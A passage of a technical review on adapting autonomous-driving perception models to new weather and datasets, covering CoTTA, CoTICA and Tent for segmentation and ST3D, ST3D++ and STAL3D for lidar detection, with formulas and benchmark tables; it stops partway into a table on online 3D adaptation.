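CoTTA keeps a frozen copy of the source model and two copies that change, a student and a teacher. Each incoming image x goes through five steps:

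1. The source model predicts x. CoTTA takes low confidence as a sign that the image is far from the training conditions.
2. The teacher produces a pseudo-label y′, which is a full set of class probabilities. If the source model's confidence reaches a threshold, y′ is the teacher's ordinary prediction. Otherwise, the teacher predicts N altered copies of the image and CoTTA averages the results:

 y′ = (1/N) Σ_i teacher(aug_i(x))

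 On ACDC, the copies are the image at seven sizes, from half to double, with and without a horizontal flip.
3. The student predicts probabilities ŷ and takes one gradient step on

 loss = − Σ_c y′_c log ŷ_c

 This step changes all the trainable weights, whereas Tent changes only the normalisation parameters.
4. The teacher's weights θ′ move slightly towards the student's weights θ:

 θ′ ← α θ′ + (1 − α) θ

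5. CoTTA picks a small random share of the student's weights and sets them back to their source values. For a layer with weights W and source weights W₀,

 W ← M ⊙ W₀ + (1 − M) ⊙ W

 where each entry of the mask M is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry.

The rest of the vehicle would use the teacher's prediction, not the student's.

Unlike entropy minimization, the loss in step 3 pulls the student's prediction toward the teacher's. Its gradient with respect to the student's logit for class k is ŷ_k − y′_k, which is zero when the two predictions match. Suppose the student gives a foggy pixel probabilities of 0.6 for pole, 0.3 for pedestrian and 0.1 for vegetation. An entropy step would raise the probability of pole. If the teacher's averaged prediction is 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the gradients are 0.15, −0.15 and 0, so descent lowers the logit for pole and raises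 the logit for pedestrian. This can correct the student's mistake if the teacher's prediction is closer to the truth.

The moving average is meant to make the teacher more accurate than the student. A common choice is α = 0.999, which moves the teacher's weights only a thousandth of the way towards the student's after each image, so one bad update hardly affects them. Averaging predictions over altered copies of an image can correct mistakes that the teacher makes on only some of the copies. For example, if it recognises a distant pedestrian only when the image is enlarged, the enlarged copies can shift the average towards the correct label, but averaging won't fix a mistake it makes at every size. Wang, Fink and colleagues also found that altering images the model already handles well sometimes made its predictions worse, which is why step 2 has a threshold.

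Random restoration limits how far the student can drift. At p = 0.01, the value in the original experiments, each weight returns to its source value once every 100 images on average, and about 98% of weights have done so at least once after 400 images. Only about 1% of weights are restored at each image, so the student keeps most of what it has recently learned. Wang, Fink and colleagues added this step because a model that has learned from a very hard stretch of images may not recover by itself when conditions become easier.

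They measured the contribution of each part in image classification. On CIFAR-10-C, the model went through 15 types of corruption in a row. The table gives the error (%) on the first, twelfth and last types, and the mean over all 15:

| Method | Gaussian noise (1st) | Contrast (12th) | JPEG compression (15th) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New statistics only | 28.1 | 12.6 | 27.3 | 20.4 |
| Tent | 24.8 | 20.3 | 24.9 | 20.7 |
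| Averaged teacher | 27.2 | 13.1 | 19.9 | 18.3 |
| Teacher and altered images | 24.5 | 13.6 | 18.7 | 17.4 |
| Full CoTTA, with restoration | 24.3 | 10.6 | 17.3 | 16.2 |

The averaged teacher did worse than Tent at first but much better later. Altered images helped most with the early noise. Restoration made almost no difference at the start but had lowered the error three points by the twelfth corruption, as expected of a protection against drift.

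On ACDC, CoTTA averaged 58.6%, 1.9 points above the source model, and 58.4% in the repeat by Tan and colleagues. Its scores barely changed from the first round to the tenth, whereas Tent's declined. In fog it scored 70.9% in the first round and 70.8% in the tenth, and in snow it scored 59.7% in both. CoTTA helped least at night, where the source model was weakest. Its tenth-round night score was 0.7 points above the source model's in the original experiment and 0.2 points above in the repeat.

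CoTTA also depends on a reasonably good source model. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-Aware Test-Time Segmentation for Continual Domain Shifts*, trained the model on frames from the video game GTA instead of Cityscapes and ran three rounds of ACDC. CoTTA lowered the source model's score from 37.7% to 36.6% in the first round, 35.7% in the second and 35.1% in the third. It also lowered the score on the driving images of BDD100K, from 41.2% to 40.5%. A teacher that begins as a copy of a weak model gives the student many wrong labels, and averaging corrects only some of them.

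### A threshold for each class in each image

CoTTA uses one confidence threshold for every class and image, but weather affects some classes more than others. In examples from Lee and colleagues, the model labels the sky around streetlights as trees at night and confuses snow-covered roads with sidewalks. Their method, CoTICA, keeps CoTTA's teacher and student but sets a separate threshold for each class in each image.

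For every class c, CoTICA collects the pixels that the teacher assigns to it and sorts them from most to least confident. It takes the confidence one fifth of the way down the list, φ_c, and blends it with a fixed starting value of 0.99:

τ_c = 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × φ_c

Pixels whose confidence reaches τ_c keep the teacher's ordinary prediction as their pseudo-label. The others get the average of the teacher's predictions over 14 altered copies of the image, so the threshold doesn't discard any pixels.

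If φ is 0.99 for road and 0.60 for sky in a night image, the thresholds are 0.99 and 0.951. Even a class with φ close to zero would have a threshold of about 0.89, so the adjustment is modest. Most uncertain sky pixels still fall below their threshold and get the averaged label. Lee and colleagues find that classes with lower thresholds use altered images more often, because their confidence falls further than the threshold does.

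CoTICA also gives difficult classes more weight in the loss. It keeps a running average δ_c of the teacher's confidence in each class and multiplies that class's loss by (1 − δ_c)³. A class with δ_c = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.001, and one with δ_c = 0.5 gets 0.125. The published formula averages confidence over the whole image, so a class that covers few pixels can get a large weight even if the model recognises it easily. The larger weight may help with pedestrians and poles, but it also increases the effect of wrong labels for them.

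Over three rounds of ACDC, CoTICA averaged 62.9%, compared with 58.6% for CoTTA and 56.7% for the source model. The thresholds alone gave 62.4% and the class weights alone gave 61.3%, so their gains overlap. The best earlier method in the comparison, MoASE, reached 62.2%. CoTICA's 0.7-point lead is small, given that two runs of Tent under the same ten-round protocol differed by 0.4 points.

Night remained the hardest condition. CoTICA scored 44.4% at night in the third round, four points above the source model but slightly below three earlier methods. EATA-C, designed to improve calibration, reached 48.7% at night after ten rounds and averaged 61.6% overall. CoTICA's average of 62.9% covers only three rounds, so it doesn't show which method would be ahead after ten.

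CoTTA and CoTICA may need 14 additional teacher predictions for the extra views of a single image, on top of the student's forward and backward passes. Lee and colleagues name efficiency as a limitation and report that cutting the number of trained parameters with LoRA, a standard technique for more efficient fine-tuning, lowered accuracy. A car that must process every frame has to finish this computation within its frame interval or adapt on only some frames.

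### Artificial weather on Cityscapes-C

Cityscapes-C consists of Cityscapes images with computed brightness changes, fog, frost and snow. Lee and colleagues ran ten rounds of these four conditions. DAT, which updates a small subset of the weights, and SVDP, which learns small changes to the input image, are two earlier methods for segmentation. The first two columns of scores are averages over the four conditions in one round, calculated from the published results (mIoU, %):

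| Method | Round 1 | Round 10 | Reported mean of ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 53.7 | 53.7 | 53.6 |
| Tent | 53.3 | 45.0 | 48.8 |
| CoTTA | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| DAT | 61.5 | 57.4 | 59.6 |
| SVDP | 61.8 | 59.5 | 59.9 |
| CoTICA | 60.1 | 59.6 | 60.3 |

As on ACDC, Tent declined and CoTTA stayed level. DAT had a much better average than CoTTA, but its scores were falling. By the tenth round, it scored 72.0% on brightened images and 66.4% in fog, below the source model's 75.7% and 67.3%. It still did far better than the source model in frost and snow, so its average didn't show that adaptation had begun to lower scores in the two easier conditions.

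Recomputing the normalisation statistics helped DeepLabV3+, which uses batch normalisation throughout, although it had lowered SegFormer's score on ACDC by 4.7 points. It raised DeepLabV3+'s score in artificial snow from 4.1% to 39.1% and its average over all conditions from 37.2% to 53.6%. Whether a method suits a vehicle therefore depends on the vehicle's network as well as the weather.

Tent's decline on DeepLabV3+ was also steeper. It was about one point better than new statistics alone in the first round, but its score on brightened images then fell from 70.1% to 39.2%. Its ten-round mean of 42.9% was still above the source model's 37.2%, but that mean is misleading because Tent averaged only about 30% in the tenth round, by which point the unadapted source model would have served the car better.

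### Gradual change and the return to daylight

Weather usually changes more gradually than in these tests. The simulated sequences in SHIFT start in clear daylight, move slowly to night, fog or rain, and then return. Lee and colleagues tested a DeepLabV3 network on them (mIoU, %):

| Change | Source model | Tent | CoTTA | CoTICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day to night | 55.5 | 55.3 | 57.4 | 57.6 |
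| Clear to fog | 44.2 | 43.1 | 44.4 | 45.2 |
| Clear to rain | 46.7 | 49.7 | 48.6 | 48.9 |

CoTICA's advantage over CoTTA shrank to less than one point, and Tent was the best method in rain. Adaptation again achieved little in fog.

In other tests on similar streams, however, *AR-TTA* (2023) found that existing methods did significantly worse than the source model. It used one benchmark made from SHIFT and another adapted from CLAD-C, a driving benchmark for continual learning. Both measure accuracy in classifying single objects, not segmentation. The existing methods estimated normalisation statistics poorly from small batches of consecutive, similar inputs. *AR-TTA* proposes adding a small memory of stored examples to the self-training to keep the model from forgetting.

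Adapting to a new condition can also lower accuracy when the old one returns. Sun and colleagues used Tent to adapt a model on SHIFT, and the model did not regain its daylight accuracy after the simulated night. The learning rate that worked best for the new condition also caused the largest loss of accuracy in daylight.

Sun and colleagues also compared sequences of a basic length with others 10 and 100 times as long, and found that slower changes needed lower learning rates. This makes it hard to choose a rate in practice, because no one knows in advance whether fog will arrive over a minute or an hour. A rate suited to fast change makes the model forget more than necessary during slow change.

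ACDC can't reveal this kind of forgetting because its cycle contains no clear weather. CoTTA's steady scores show that it still handles fog after adapting to snow, but they don't show whether it still handles clear weather, which the source model was trained on and most cars drive in most often.

### The moving teacher over longer runs

CoTTA's teacher is an average of all the students so far, and the students learn from the teacher. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, write out the average after n images:

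θ′_n = αⁿ θ₀ + (1 − α) Σ_i α^(n−i) θ_i

where θ₀ is the source model, θ_i is the student after image i, and the sum runs from 1 to n. The first term shrinks with every image. At α = 0.999, it halves every 693 images, or every 69 seconds if a car updates on ten frames per second. After one round of ACDC, the source model's direct share is about 20%, and after ten rounds it is practically zero. Random restoration keeps returning some source values to the student, but the rest of the teacher consists of weights that learned from earlier pseudo-labels, including the wrong ones. Sójka and colleagues conclude that averaging delays the accumulation of errors without preventing it.

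They tested this on CarlaTTA, a simulated driving dataset, with a sequence that changes gradually from day to night. They repeated it 20 times and compared ordinary CoTTA with a version whose teacher keeps the source weights permanently (the equivalent of α = 1) and whose student makes the final predictions. The source model scored 58.4%. These are the averages over the whole run (mIoU, %):

| Learning rate | CoTTA | CoTTA with a fixed teacher |
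|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 4.9 | 21.6 |
| 0.0025 | 33.9 | 54.3 |
| 0.00025 (default) | 50.9 | 60.8 |
| 0.000025 | 58.0 | 61.3 |
| 0.0000025 | 61.5 | 61.7 |

CoTTA got worse over the run at every learning rate except the lowest, the only one at which it beat the source model. The default learning rate came from work on sequences of normal length, which had given no sign that it was too high. With a fixed teacher, the student beat the source model at the three lowest rates, with little difference between them. The researchers saved time by using one altered copy of each image instead of many, which made little difference in their own checks.

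A student can learn from a frozen teacher because the two receive different versions of the same image. To match the teacher, the student has to make consistent predictions across those versions. The teacher still makes mistakes in unfamiliar weather, but they don't build up during adaptation because the student's updates can't change the teacher.

The fixed teacher's stability limits how much the student can learn. On the image classification benchmark ImageNet-C, repeated 20 times, ordinary CoTTA reached 52.8% accuracy, while the fixed-teacher version reached 35.4%. A teacher that was updated ten times more slowly than usual (α = 0.9999) beat the fixed one over 20 repetitions of a classification sequence but fell behind it when Sójka and colleagues extended the test to 100. The best α for a car therefore depends on how long it will run between resets.

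The same classification experiments cast doubt on random restoration. Sójka and colleagues varied the restoration probability p on four image benchmarks, each repeated 20 times. The best value ranged from 0.1 on CIFAR-10-C to 0.00001 on DomainNet-126, a set of images including photographs and drawings. Average accuracy was 51.2% with their default of 0.001, 52.4% with no restoration, and 32% with p = 0.01, the value in the original CoTTA experiments. Restoration can help, as it did on the single pass through CIFAR-10-C, but with the wrong probability it can be worse than no restoration. *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction* (2023) also reports that random restoration failed to prevent forgetting on ImageNet-C with 50,000 images per corruption. The method in that paper instead continually mixes the source weights with the current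 ones, so every weight moves back a little at each step.

### Half an hour of images and months of driving

Ten rounds of ACDC amount to 16,000 updates, and a camera recording ten frames a second produces that many images in under 27 minutes. The test is long compared with most benchmarks, but it provides little evidence about a car that adapts on every frame for a whole working day, let alone for months.

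Because the images repeat, from the second round onwards the model is predicting images it has already trained on. When a method improves between rounds, as EATA-C did from 59.8% to 62.3%, the published scores don't show whether it learned something general about bad weather or adjusted to those particular 1,600 images. Tent's decline is easier to interpret, since the model got worse even on images it had seen several times.

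Repeating the same conditions also leaves out much of what changes over months. Every round contains the same streets and proportions of road and pedestrians, with equal amounts of fog, night, rain and snow. A real car might drive through six dry weeks before the first snow, move to a city with different road markings, or collect dirt on its lens. A method with slow-moving averages could behave differently after six weeks of one condition than after 400 images of it.

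The number of rounds can change which settings look best. Lee and colleagues varied how quickly CoTICA's class weights follow recent images. The fastest setting they tested scored highest in the first two rounds but dropped sharply in the third, so it would have looked best in a two-round experiment. Their main ACDC results stop after three rounds, when Tent's average was 55.7%, one point below the source model. After ten rounds, the gap was more than four points.

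A more informative test would hold out some images of each condition from adaptation and score the model on them after every round, along with clear-weather images from Cityscapes. This would show whether the model had learned about fog in general and how much performance it had lost in clear weather.

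## Offline self-training of lidar object detectors

Offline self-training adapts a lidar detector on stored, unlabelled scans before the detector is used in the new conditions. *ST3D* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure that later methods build on or use as a baseline. The evidence comes from driving datasets, with one test in simulated rain, and nearly all of it measures detection accuracy, not calibration.

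### Badly fitted boxes and objects with no box

In lidar detection, a pseudo-label is a box with a class, centre, length, width, height, heading and score, whereas a pixel's pseudo-label is a single class. The box can have the right class but the wrong size, and a detector trained on it then learns the wrong size.

Detectors trained in one country often predict boxes of the wrong size in another because car sizes differ. *ST3D++* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2021), the follow-up to ST3D, notes that cars in the American Waymo dataset are about 0.9 metres longer on average than those in the German KITTI dataset. If a car measuring 3.9 × 1.6 × 1.5 metres lies entirely inside a predicted box of 4.8 × 1.8 × 1.6 metres, the intersection over union is 9.36/13.82, or about 0.68. The detector has found the car, but the usual test for cars requires an overlap of 0.7, so the box counts as an error.

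In segmentation, a pixel without a pseudo-label drops out of the loss, but in detection a missing box still affects training. A detector scores many preset candidate boxes, called anchors, across the scene, and training treats every anchor that matches no label as background. If the pseudo-labels omit a pedestrian, training lowers the pedestrian score where the pedestrian stands.

The detectors in these studies use focal loss, which multiplies the loss of a background anchor by p^γ, where p is the anchor's predicted object probability and γ is usually 2. An unlabelled pedestrian is treated as background, so its loss is multiplied by 0.25 if p is 0.5 and by 0.0025 if p is 0.05. The penalty is therefore largest for the missed objects to which the detector gave the highest probabilities.

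### ST3D, step by step

ST3D begins with the labelled source data. While training the source model, random object scaling stretches or shrinks individual objects. It expresses the lidar points inside a box relative to the box's centre and heading, then multiplies their coordinates by random factors:

(p_l, p_w, p_h) → (r_l p_l, r_w p_w, r_h p_h)

The box scales by the same factors, which range from 0.75 to 1.1, so a 4.8-metre Waymo car can become between 3.6 and about 5.3 metres long. The detector learns to estimate an object's size from its points instead of defaulting to the American average. The range allows more shrinking than enlarging, which suits KITTI's smaller cars.

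The detector then predicts boxes on the target scans. ST3D scores each box by how well it should fit, using two extra network layers that predict its overlap u with the real object. During training, their loss is

loss = − û log u − (1 − û) log(1 − u)

where û is the measured overlap with the label. On source data, that label is a human annotation. During self-training, it is a pseudo-label, so the layers learn to predict agreement with the detector's own earlier boxes.

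Two thresholds then sort the boxes:

- At u ≥ 0.6, ST3D accepts the box as a training label.
- At 0.25 ≤ u < 0.6, it ignores the box and leaves that region out of the loss, so the detector learns neither "object" nor "background" there.
- At u < 0.25, it rejects the box, and the region becomes background.

ST3D uses a memory bank to carry accepted and ignored boxes from one round to the next. It compares each stored box with the new box that overlaps it most. If the overlap is at least 0.1, it treats them as the same object and keeps the box with the higher score. It doesn't average them, because averaging two boxes with very different headings can produce one that fits neither. New boxes without a match enter the memory. If a stored box has no match, ST3D keeps it after one missed round, marks it as ignored after two in a row and deletes it after three.

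ST3D trains the detector on the stored labels for two epochs (passes through the target scans), then predicts and merges boxes again. The accepted boxes mostly contain easy objects, which the detector could memorise. To make them harder, ST3D rotates and rescales the scenes and objects at random, and widens the range of these changes by a factor of 1.2 every five epochs. By the last of six stages, the range is about 2.5 times its initial width.

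The numbers in this example are invented. A Waymo-trained detector predicts a length of 4.4 metres, with a score of 0.52, for a parked car in a German street. The real length is 3.9 metres. In the first round, ST3D stores the box but does not train on it. The detector learns from clearer cars nearby, and in the second round it predicts a length of 4.1 metres with a score of 0.66. The new box overlaps the stored one by far more than 0.1 and has a higher score, so it replaces the stored box and becomes a training label, although it is still 0.2 metres too long.

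If a later round produced a perfect 3.9-metre box with a score of 0.63, the memory would still keep the stored 4.1-metre box. ST3D doesn't rescore stored boxes with the newer detector, so an inflated score can keep a poor box in memory as long as new boxes keep matching it. A cyclist further down the same street, detected with a score of 0.15, would have counted as background from the first round.

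### Results between four datasets

Waymo and KITTI both use 64-beam lidar, with about 160,000 and 118,000 points per scan respectively. Lyft, also from the US, has 69,000. nuScenes, recorded in the US and Singapore with a 32-beam sensor, has 25,000. The table gives average precision (%) for cars at a 3D overlap of 0.7. SECOND-IoU and PV-RCNN are detector designs, and "supervised" means the same design trained on labelled target data.

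| Transfer | SECOND-IoU: source model | ST3D | Supervised | PV-RCNN: source model | ST3D | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo to KITTI | 27.5 | 61.8 | 73.5 | 22.0 | 64.8 | 82.5 |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 17.9 | 54.1 | 73.5 | 37.2 | 70.9 | 82.5 |
| Waymo to Lyft | 54.3 | 59.2 | 68.8 | 58.5 | 60.5 | 71.7 |
| Waymo to nuScenes | 17.2 | 20.2 | 34.9 | 21.5 | 23.0 | 38.6 |

For SECOND-IoU, ST3D closed 75% of the gap to supervised training on Waymo to KITTI, but only 17% on Waymo to nuScenes.

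Most of the KITTI gain came from random object scaling, before self-training began. Scaling alone raised SECOND-IoU's score from 27.5% to 54.7%, and self-training then added 7.2 points. Without scaling, self-training raised the score by 7.3 points, to 34.8%.

At a looser overlap threshold of 0.5, the Waymo source model already scored 89.9% on KITTI, compared with 89.5% for ST3D and 92.3% for the supervised detector. The source model was finding the German cars but drawing boxes that fitted them badly. The headline gain of 34 points is thus mainly a gain in box fit, which matters for planning a path past a parked car but is different from detecting cars that the vehicle would otherwise have missed.

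Even under the looser test, ST3D scored only 39.0% on nuScenes, compared with 37.6% for the source model and 58.9% for the supervised detector, so much of the gap had causes other than box fit. Yang and colleagues explain in the follow-up that a detector trained on dense scans gives low confidence scores where points are sparse, so it produces too few good pseudo-labels to learn from. Moving from sparse to dense scans is easier, as the nuScenes-to-KITTI results show.

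When developers know the average object size in the target data, they can rescale the source objects to match it. Combining this older technique, called SN, with ST3D brought SECOND-IoU to 73.4% on KITTI, level with the supervised detector. However, Yang and colleagues trained the supervised detector under the same constraints as self-training, with coarse spatial resolution and without a common augmentation that pastes extra labelled objects into scans. With finer resolution and the augmentation, it scored 81.9%.

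### Which parts of the procedure matter

To separate the components, Yang and colleagues started from a source model with target-size rescaling and added one part at a time on Waymo to KITTI:

| Version | Average precision, % |
|---|---|
| Rescaled source model | 59.2 |
| Plain self-training | 65.9 |
| With ignored boxes | 67.4 |
| With overlap scoring | 70.6 |
| With memory bank | 72.5 |
| With augmentation curriculum | 73.4 |

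Plain self-training gave almost half the gain. The measured gain from each added part depends on the order in which the parts were added, but tests that removed one part from the full method gave consistent results. Removing the memory's rule for unmatched boxes lowered the score to 70.9%, and removing all augmentation lowered it to 66.7%. The curriculum added less than a point over constant-strength augmentation.

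The upper threshold had the sharpest effect. With the lower threshold fixed at 0.25, the score rose from 68.0% at an upper threshold of 0.25 to 73.4% at 0.6, then dropped to 66.2% at 0.7. A low threshold lets in many false or badly fitted boxes, but setting it too high leaves too few objects to learn from. An engineer without target labels can't tell where the drop begins. Somewhat reassuringly, ST3D also improved five further transfers without retuning, although the gains ranged from 2.2 points (Lyft to nuScenes) to 16.2 points (nuScenes to Lyft).

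Raising the lower threshold to 0.6 removes the ignored group, so every box below 0.6 becomes background. This reduced performance by 3.3 points. It is the most direct measurement of the effect of training a detector to treat its own uncertain detections as background, but it covers only cars and a fairly dense sensor.

### How well the score tracks overlap

Yang and colleagues plotted scores against true overlap and found that predicted overlap followed it much more closely than class confidence did. Using predicted overlap instead of class confidence raised the full method's result, with rescaling, from 69.6% to 73.4%. The same change improved the supervised detector by only 0.4 points, so the choice of score matters more in self-training, where the score also determines what the detector learns next.

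The ST3D++ study reports what share of boxes were correct at each score level (%):

| Score | Car, predicted overlap | Car, class confidence | Pedestrian, predicted overlap | Pedestrian, class confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 18 | 40 | 11 | 38 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 34 | 51 | 38 | 55 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 63 | 66 | 80 | 76 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 87 | 80 | 67 | 90 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 93 | 92 | no boxes | 94 |

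Class confidence for cars is close to calibrated here, since about 40% of boxes with a confidence near 0.45 were correct. Predicted overlap estimates a different quantity, so it looks overconfident in the same range. A box that overlaps a car by 0.45 is a poor box, so a low share of correct boxes is expected at that level. For choosing labels, it is more useful that the share of correct boxes rises steeply with the score, from 18% to 93% for cars.

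Even so, more than a third of the car detections with a predicted overlap between 0.6 and 0.7 were wrong, and ST3D's default threshold accepts them. For pedestrians, the share of correct detections fell from 80% to 67% as predicted overlap rose from 0.6–0.7 to 0.7–0.8. The network can fit a box closely around a pole or tree trunk with a well-defined shape, so predicted overlap alone is weak evidence of whether the object is a person.

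### Cleaner labels and help from source data

ST3D++ therefore combines both scores:

o = φ p + (1 − φ) u

where p is class confidence, u is predicted overlap and φ is between 0 and 0.5, depending on the transfer. With φ = 0.5, a pole with a predicted overlap of 0.75 and a pedestrian confidence of 0.35 gets a combined score of 0.55. ST3D++ ignores it, where ST3D would have accepted it as a pedestrian. Compared with predicted overlap alone, the combined score raised pedestrian precision on Waymo to KITTI from 51.9% to 56.1%. Cyclists gained half a point and cars nothing.

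The other main change is to train on labelled source scans and pseudo-labelled target scans together. The human labels counteract some of the wrong gradients from incorrect pseudo-labels and provide examples of hard cases, such as poles next to pedestrians, that the detector might have mislabelled in the target data. Engineers have to keep the source data for this, which Tent and ST3D's self-training stage don't require.

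Mixing the two datasets also mixes their batch-normalisation statistics. ST3D++ therefore computes a separate mean and variance for each dataset but uses the same scale γ and shift β for both. Adding source data without this separation lowered car precision from 73.4% to 68.1%. With separate statistics, car precision reached 74.6% and cyclist precision rose from 53.5% to 60.8%. These tests again used target-size rescaling.

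Zhang, Zhou and Huang (2024), in *STAL3D*, add feature alignment. A small network, the domain classifier, looks at the detector's internal features and guesses whether they came from a source or a target scan. Its training loss is

loss = − log D(source features) − log(1 − D(target features))

where D is the predicted probability that the features come from the source. The classifier lowers this loss, while the layers that produce the features receive the gradient with its sign reversed and so learn to raise it. If training succeeds, the classifier can no longer tell the datasets apart, and what the detector learned from source labels should carry over better.

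Objects occupy only about 5% of a lidar scan, most of which is empty ground, so STAL3D applies the alignment only to the 20% of positions with the highest class scores. In Waymo-to-KITTI tests with self-training, this restriction raised the result from 61.9% with whole-scene alignment to 65.5%.

Alignment alone, without self-training or object scaling, lowered the source model's precision from 27.5% to 20.2%. Aligning features doesn't teach the detector how large German cars are. STAL3D's largest gain over self-training came from dropping length, width and height from the box loss on source scans while keeping position and heading. This change raised precision from 65.5% to 69.8%.

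STAL3D also omits the class loss on target scans, because similar shapes make the pseudo-labels' classes unreliable. A useful side effect, which Zhang and colleagues don't emphasise, is that training no longer treats objects without a pseudo-label as background. Without this loss, the detector must learn to classify objects from source labels and aligned features alone.

The table compares the methods on SECOND-IoU without target-size information. It gives average precision (%) at an overlap of 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists.

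| Transfer and class | Source model | ST3D | ST3D++ | STAL3D | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo to KITTI, car | 27.5 | 61.8 | 65.6 | 69.8 | 73.5 |
| Waymo to KITTI, pedestrian | 43.1 | 48.3 | 53.9 | 56.9 | 41.3 |
| Waymo to KITTI, cyclist | 43.8 | 46.1 | 53.4 | 57.2 | 60.3 |
| Waymo to nuScenes, car | 17.2 | 20.2 | 20.9 | 22.1 | 34.9 |
| Waymo to nuScenes, pedestrian | 5.0 | 5.1 | 8.9 | 12.4 | 18.9 |
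| Waymo to nuScenes, cyclist | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 11.7 |

Both papers say that their methods can surpass supervised training. They do for pedestrians on KITTI, but so does the source model without adaptation. KITTI has only 3,712 training scans, compared with 158,081 in Waymo, so a detector trained on KITTI alone is a weak baseline for rarer classes. On nuScenes, which has 28,130 labelled training scans, the adapted detectors remain far behind the supervised detector.

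Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated rain of up to 100 millimetres per hour on KITTI scans. For cars, the Waymo source model scored 23.7%, ST3D 37.6%, ST3D++ 42.3% and STAL3D 47.6%, compared with 47.2% for supervised training. The test shows that STAL3D handles added noise and lost points, but because the rain was simulated, it does not show how the method copes with spray from a real lorry.

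### Results in 2025 and 2026

Later methods mostly address the difference in point density and replace the memory bank with a slowly updated teacher like CoTTA's. DTS (2023) randomly adds or removes laser beams during training to expose the detector to scans of many densities. CMDA (2024) uses camera images to improve training on the source data, CMT (2024) builds mixed scans from both datasets, and GroupEXP-DA (2024) groups objects into types that the datasets share.

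MMAssist extends DTS with help from cameras. Zhao, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Multi-Modal Assistance for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation on Point Cloud 3D Object Detection*, train the detector's lidar features to resemble image features and text descriptions of the same objects, which vary less between datasets than lidar points do. A ready-made image detector also supplies extra pseudo-labels for objects more than 30 metres away. The finished detector needs only lidar. The comparison below uses SECOND-IoU and cars at an overlap of 0.7 (%):

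| Method | nuScenes to KITTI | Waymo to KITTI | Waymo to nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 17.9 | 27.5 | 17.2 |
| ST3D | 54.1 | 61.8 | 20.2 |
| DTS | 66.6 | 71.5 | 23.0 |
| CMDA | 69.0 | not reported | 24.6 |
| CMT | 68.1 | 72.1 | 24.3 |
| GroupEXP-DA | 68.2 | 73.7 | 24.4 |
| MMAssist | 69.8 | 70.4 | 24.6 |
| Supervised | 73.5 | 73.5 | 34.9 |

On KITTI, the remaining differences are small, and no method is best in every setting. The supervised row repeats the deliberately limited detector from the ST3D experiments, so the gap to a well-trained detector is larger than the table shows. Waymo to nuScenes has improved by 4.4 points since ST3D but is still ten points below the supervised detector. With PV-RCNN, the gap is again smaller on KITTI. MMAssist reaches 78.1% on nuScenes to KITTI, compared with 82.5% for the supervised detector, and 27.0% on Waymo to nuScenes, compared with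 38.6%.

*Towards Cross-Platform Generalization* (2026) still uses ST3D as the second training stage when moving a detector between robotic platforms, with thresholds that differ between object categories. *SimFuse3D* (2026) uses confidence to reweight localisation for the same task. Both methods therefore still depend on the detector's scores to decide how much to trust its boxes.

### What score thresholds can and cannot catch

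A threshold works well against errors that the detector is unsure about. In the Waymo-to-KITTI tests, most boxes with a predicted overlap below 0.5 were wrong, and removing them from the labels helped.

Some false boxes have high enough confidence to pass the filter. Even between 0.8 and 0.9 in class confidence, 8% of car boxes and 6% of pedestrian boxes were wrong. The memory bank filters out boxes that appear by chance in a single round, but it keeps those that recur. A pole that resembles a pedestrian will resemble one in every round, because the detector processes the same stored scan each time. Catching such errors takes information the detector lacks, such as later frames or the output of another detector or vehicle.

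Systematic size errors pass filtering for a similar reason. The layers that predict overlap were trained on source cars, so they can give a high score to an American-sized box around a German car. ST3D without random object scaling scored 92.5% at an overlap of 0.5, slightly above the supervised detector, but only 34.8% at 0.7. Self-training with overlap scores and two thresholds had found the cars but kept the wrong sizes. Changing the source training or using outside knowledge of the target sizes corrected them.

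Differences in labelling rules have the same effect. Lyft's annotators left out many roadside cars that a Waymo-trained detector finds, and datasets also differ in how tightly the boxes fit. Pseudo-labels follow the source dataset's rules with full confidence. On Lyft, correct detections of the unlabelled cars count as false positives and lower the measured precision, so ST3D's modest gain there may understate its real benefit.

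A threshold can only filter boxes the detector has produced, so it cannot recover missed objects. Zhao and colleagues measured precision by distance for adaptation from Waymo to KITTI, using a teacher-student version of PointPillars, a fast detector. Precision was 58.5% within 30 metres, 24.6% between 30 and 60 metres, and 0.2% beyond 60 metres. Adding pseudo-labels from camera images raised the middle range to 27.9% and the far range to 0.7%, and barely changed the near range. Few laser pulses return from a distant car, so a supervised detector would also struggle there, and part of the shortfall is unrelated to adaptation.

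Missing distant objects matters because a car at 50 km/h covers 60 metres in a little over four seconds. Lowering the rejection threshold would keep some low-confidence boxes around distant objects from being treated as background, though in ST3D's car tests a threshold of 0.20 scored about a point lower than 0.25. A lower threshold doesn't help if the detector produced no box for a pedestrian, because it will still be trained to treat that part of the scan as background.

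## Online adaptation of 3D perception and end-to-end driving models

ST3D can revisit a stored scan in every round and replace a poor box with a better one. A 3D model that adapts during the drive processes each scan only once, predicting boxes and training on them, so a wrong box has usually changed the weights before a later scan could reveal the error. The results below include accuracy and planning scores and some processing times, but don't show whether the adapted models' confidence matched their accuracy.

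### Lidar detection in a single pass

A typical car lidar completes ten scans a second, which leaves 100 milliseconds to process each one. *FIND* (Li, Hu and Duan, 2026) compares online methods on the SECOND-IoU detector and times them on one desktop graphics card. Every method starts from a source detector and receives unlabelled scans in batches of eight.

Two earlier methods try to make up for the missing later rounds. Reg-TTA3D (2024) uses confidence to guide the refinement of box positions and sizes, so that the detector learns from better-fitting boxes. MOS (2025) saves checkpoints, which are copies of the detector from earlier in the run, and combines the suitable ones so that its predictions don't depend on the latest update alone. FIND instead tries to remove sensor-specific patterns from the points before it creates pseudo-labels. The scores are average precision for cars (%), and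 the corruption column averages eight severe types of weather, disturbance and sensor fault on KITTI scans:

| Method | nuScenes to KITTI | Waymo to KITTI | KITTI with corruptions | Time per scan, ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
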